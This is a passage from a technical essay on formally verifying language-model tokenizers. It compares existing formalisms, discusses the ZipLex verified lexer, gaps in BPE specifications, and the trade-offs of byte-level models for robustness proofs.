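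The last step therefore takes the most computation, because the verifier must bound the network's output on a whole group. Most verifiers would need a separate set of allowed tokens for each position, as in the small example. But a replacement near the start of a text can split one token into two and shift every later token by one position. If another replacement does the same near the end, the two token sequences have the same length, but the tokens between the edits are offset by one position, so the sets at those positions mix unrelated tokens. Splitting the groups further by the location of the edit makes the sets smaller but requires more queries.

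### What existing formalisms define

In the following table, "yes" means that a formalism defines the item in general, and "part" that it covers only some cases or stages.

| Formalism | Text domain | Encoding | Decoding | Possible token sequences | Tensors | Edits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastaldi and colleagues | part | part | part | part | | | yes |
| Berglund and van der Merwe | | part | | | | | |
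| Cognetta and Okazaki | | part | | part | | part | |
| Nidhögg, *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* | part | part | | part | | | |
| Vieira and colleagues, canonical models | | | part | part | | | part |
| Snæbjarnarson and colleagues | | | yes | | | | yes |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | | | | part | part | | |
| *TorchLean* | | | | | yes | | |
| *RS-Del* | | | | | | yes | |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | | | part | | | | part |
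| Qin and colleagues | | | | | | | part |

Every column has an entry, but all the entries in the encoding column are partial. Gastaldi and colleagues allow any encoder, so they don't specify a particular one. The others define the merges or the cuts but leave out at least the normaliser and the chat template.

The existing formalisms also don't connect yet. Nidhögg's automata describe ways to cut text into tokens, a VNN-LIB query takes a fixed number of token IDs, and Wadhwa and colleagues' bounds cover one tokenized prompt at a time. Connecting two formalisms requires a proof that the output of one is a valid input for the other, and nobody has published such a proof for the whole path.

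### What a verified tokenizer would prove

A compiler's lexer does a similar job, cutting source code into names, numbers and operators before the compiler analyses it. *Formally Verified Linear-Time Invertible Lexing* (Chassot and Kunčak, 2025) presents ZipLex, a lexer proved correct with Stainless, a verifier for the programming language Scala. The user describes each kind of token with a regular expression, and ZipLex repeatedly takes the longest match.

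In the notation for tokenizers, their theorems are:

- τ(s) is the longest-match segmentation of s
- κ(τ(s)) = s for every string s
- τ(κ(δ)) = δ for every token sequence δ that passes a separability test

The second theorem is exactness, and the third identifies sequences that are certain to be canonical. A test is needed because the names foo and bar, printed next to each other, are read back as the single name foobar. ZipLex checks each pair of neighbouring tokens. A pair passes if no token can begin with the text of the left one followed by the first character of the right one. For example, the pair foo, 123 passes because no token begins with "foo1". Any sequence that passes the test will come back unchanged, though the test may also reject some sequences that would have come back unchanged.

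Chassot and Kunčak began with a slow, simple program and proved that each faster version gives the same results as the one before. The final code has 1,766 lines of program and 12,844 lines of specification and proof, and Stainless takes about two hours to check it. One could verify a tokenizer the same way, starting with a definition of BPE and ending with an optimised library.

The definition would have to be different, because BPE and longest match can split the same text differently, as they did with "abcd". Loading a BPE vocabulary into ZipLex would therefore give a verified program for the wrong tokenizer. *Certified Splitting* applies longest match to BPE vocabularies, but states that it measures this policy instead of BPE's own.

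The third theorem would be stronger for BPE. Suppose a longest-match lexer has the tokens a, b, c and abc. Printing and re-encoding leaves the pairs a, b and b, c unchanged, but turns the sequence a, b, c into abc. In BPE, abc is built through an intermediate merge, such as a+b, so the pair a, b is already non-canonical. Testing neighbouring pairs can therefore identify exactly the canonical sequences for the merge stage.

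The stages before and after the merges would also need proofs. GPT-style tokenizers split text using rules that look ahead to decide where whitespace belongs, and ZipLex's regular expressions don't support lookahead. Chassot and Kunčak cite other machine-checked work that does, so verifying the splitting stage may be feasible.

No published BPE implementation seems to have a complete machine-checked proof. The closest is PAIML's *bpe-tokenizer-kernel-v1*, a specification that lists six properties to prove, including exact round trips for all valid UTF-8, a token for every byte and the same result on every call. It includes a plan to check the round trip exhaustively up to a bound of 16 with Kani, a model checker for the programming language Rust, but gives no results. The six properties would also be too weak on their own, because a program that recognises the required special tokens and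 otherwise outputs one token per byte, without ever merging, satisfies all of them. The specification describes the merge step, but none of the six properties requires the program to follow it. A useful theorem would have to state that the program returns the same IDs as the defined encoder.

Extensive testing is the current substitute. Zhang and Cao report 57 billion comparisons with the Hugging Face tokenizer without a difference.

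### Models that read bytes

A model could avoid much of this by reading bytes directly. Such models used to perform clearly worse than subword models, but the gap has narrowed. *Bolmo* (2025) converts existing subword models into byte models of 1 and 7 billion parameters with little extra training, and the results remain competitive on standard benchmarks. *Byte Language Models* (2026) trains both kinds from scratch and finds that byte models predict text better at the same number of parameters but worse at the same training compute. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), which compares two models of 350 million parameters, the BPE model needs 4.9% to 9.3% fewer bits per byte on text, code and mathematics. Giving up the tokenizer can thus still worsen prediction, though for some uses a simpler proof may justify it.

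A byte-level model needs no merge list, learned vocabulary or splitting rule. Apart from special tokens, each text has exactly one encoding, so the probability of a string is a single product instead of a sum over encodings. The strings in the worked example, "ab", "aa" and "bb", are all two bytes long, so one query length is enough.

The semantics must define the text domain, because the two Unicode forms of "é" look the same but have different bytes. It must also define the special tokens, the chat template, the padding and the treatment of ill-formed output. The perturbation set must specify whether an edit changes a byte or a character, since changing one byte of a Devanagari letter can produce invalid UTF-8.

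Byte sequences are also long. In one of Zhang and Cao's benchmarks, 4 million characters make about 786,000 tokens, so a byte model would have to read at least five times as many positions. Most byte models therefore shorten the sequence inside the network, as *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes, and this brings back a form of segmentation. The byte model in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* groups bytes in fours. It would read "The cat sat" as "The ", "cat " and "sat". Inserting an x at the start would change every patch, giving "xThe", " cat" and " sat".

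*Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes the Byte Latent Transformer, which chooses patch boundaries with a small language model that estimates how predictable the next byte is. It performs about as well as BPE models at 8 billion parameters. But a proof would have to bound the small model's output for every text in S just to establish where the patches begin. This may make it harder to verify than BPE, whose merges can be represented by a finite automaton. A byte model without patches is the easiest to define, but its long sequences make the network itself harder to verify.

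### Is tokenization the real obstacle?

One could accept all of this and still think the tokenizer is a minor problem. The strongest bound-propagation method described earlier takes 16 minutes to verify a six-layer classifier against a change to one word, and a perfect definition of τ would not make it faster. The guarantees people most want from a large model also concern harm, which nobody has defined mathematically. On this view, researchers should make verifiers scale and define what they want to prove before working on tokenization.

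This is a good argument about claims such as "no prompt makes this model help with a weapon", but some useful guarantees don't depend on the size of the network. If τ(s) = τ(t), for example because s and t differ only in accents that the normaliser removes, a model of any size gives both the same answer, provided that the engine is deterministic and the sampler state is the same. A proof that no user message can produce a control token requires only the definition of the encoder. These guarantees are modest, but the second rules out a real way of attacking chat models.

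Other methods already work on large models because they only run the network and never bound its internal steps. Wadhwa and colleagues obtained sound bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the certificates based on random deletion also treat the classifier as a black box. Wadhwa and colleagues' soundness theorem takes the checker as given, so it works with any definition of harm that can be written as a program. Such a program will miss some harms, but a list of leaked email addresses or a rule against certain shell commands is precise enough to prove something about. Many properties need no definition of harm, such as the requirement that a misspelling not change a spam filter's label. Spam filters can also be small enough for existing verifiers.

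The objection is strongest for claims about many prompts to a large generative model. For these claims, a complete semantics would specify exactly which token sequences to check, but no current verifier could check them all.
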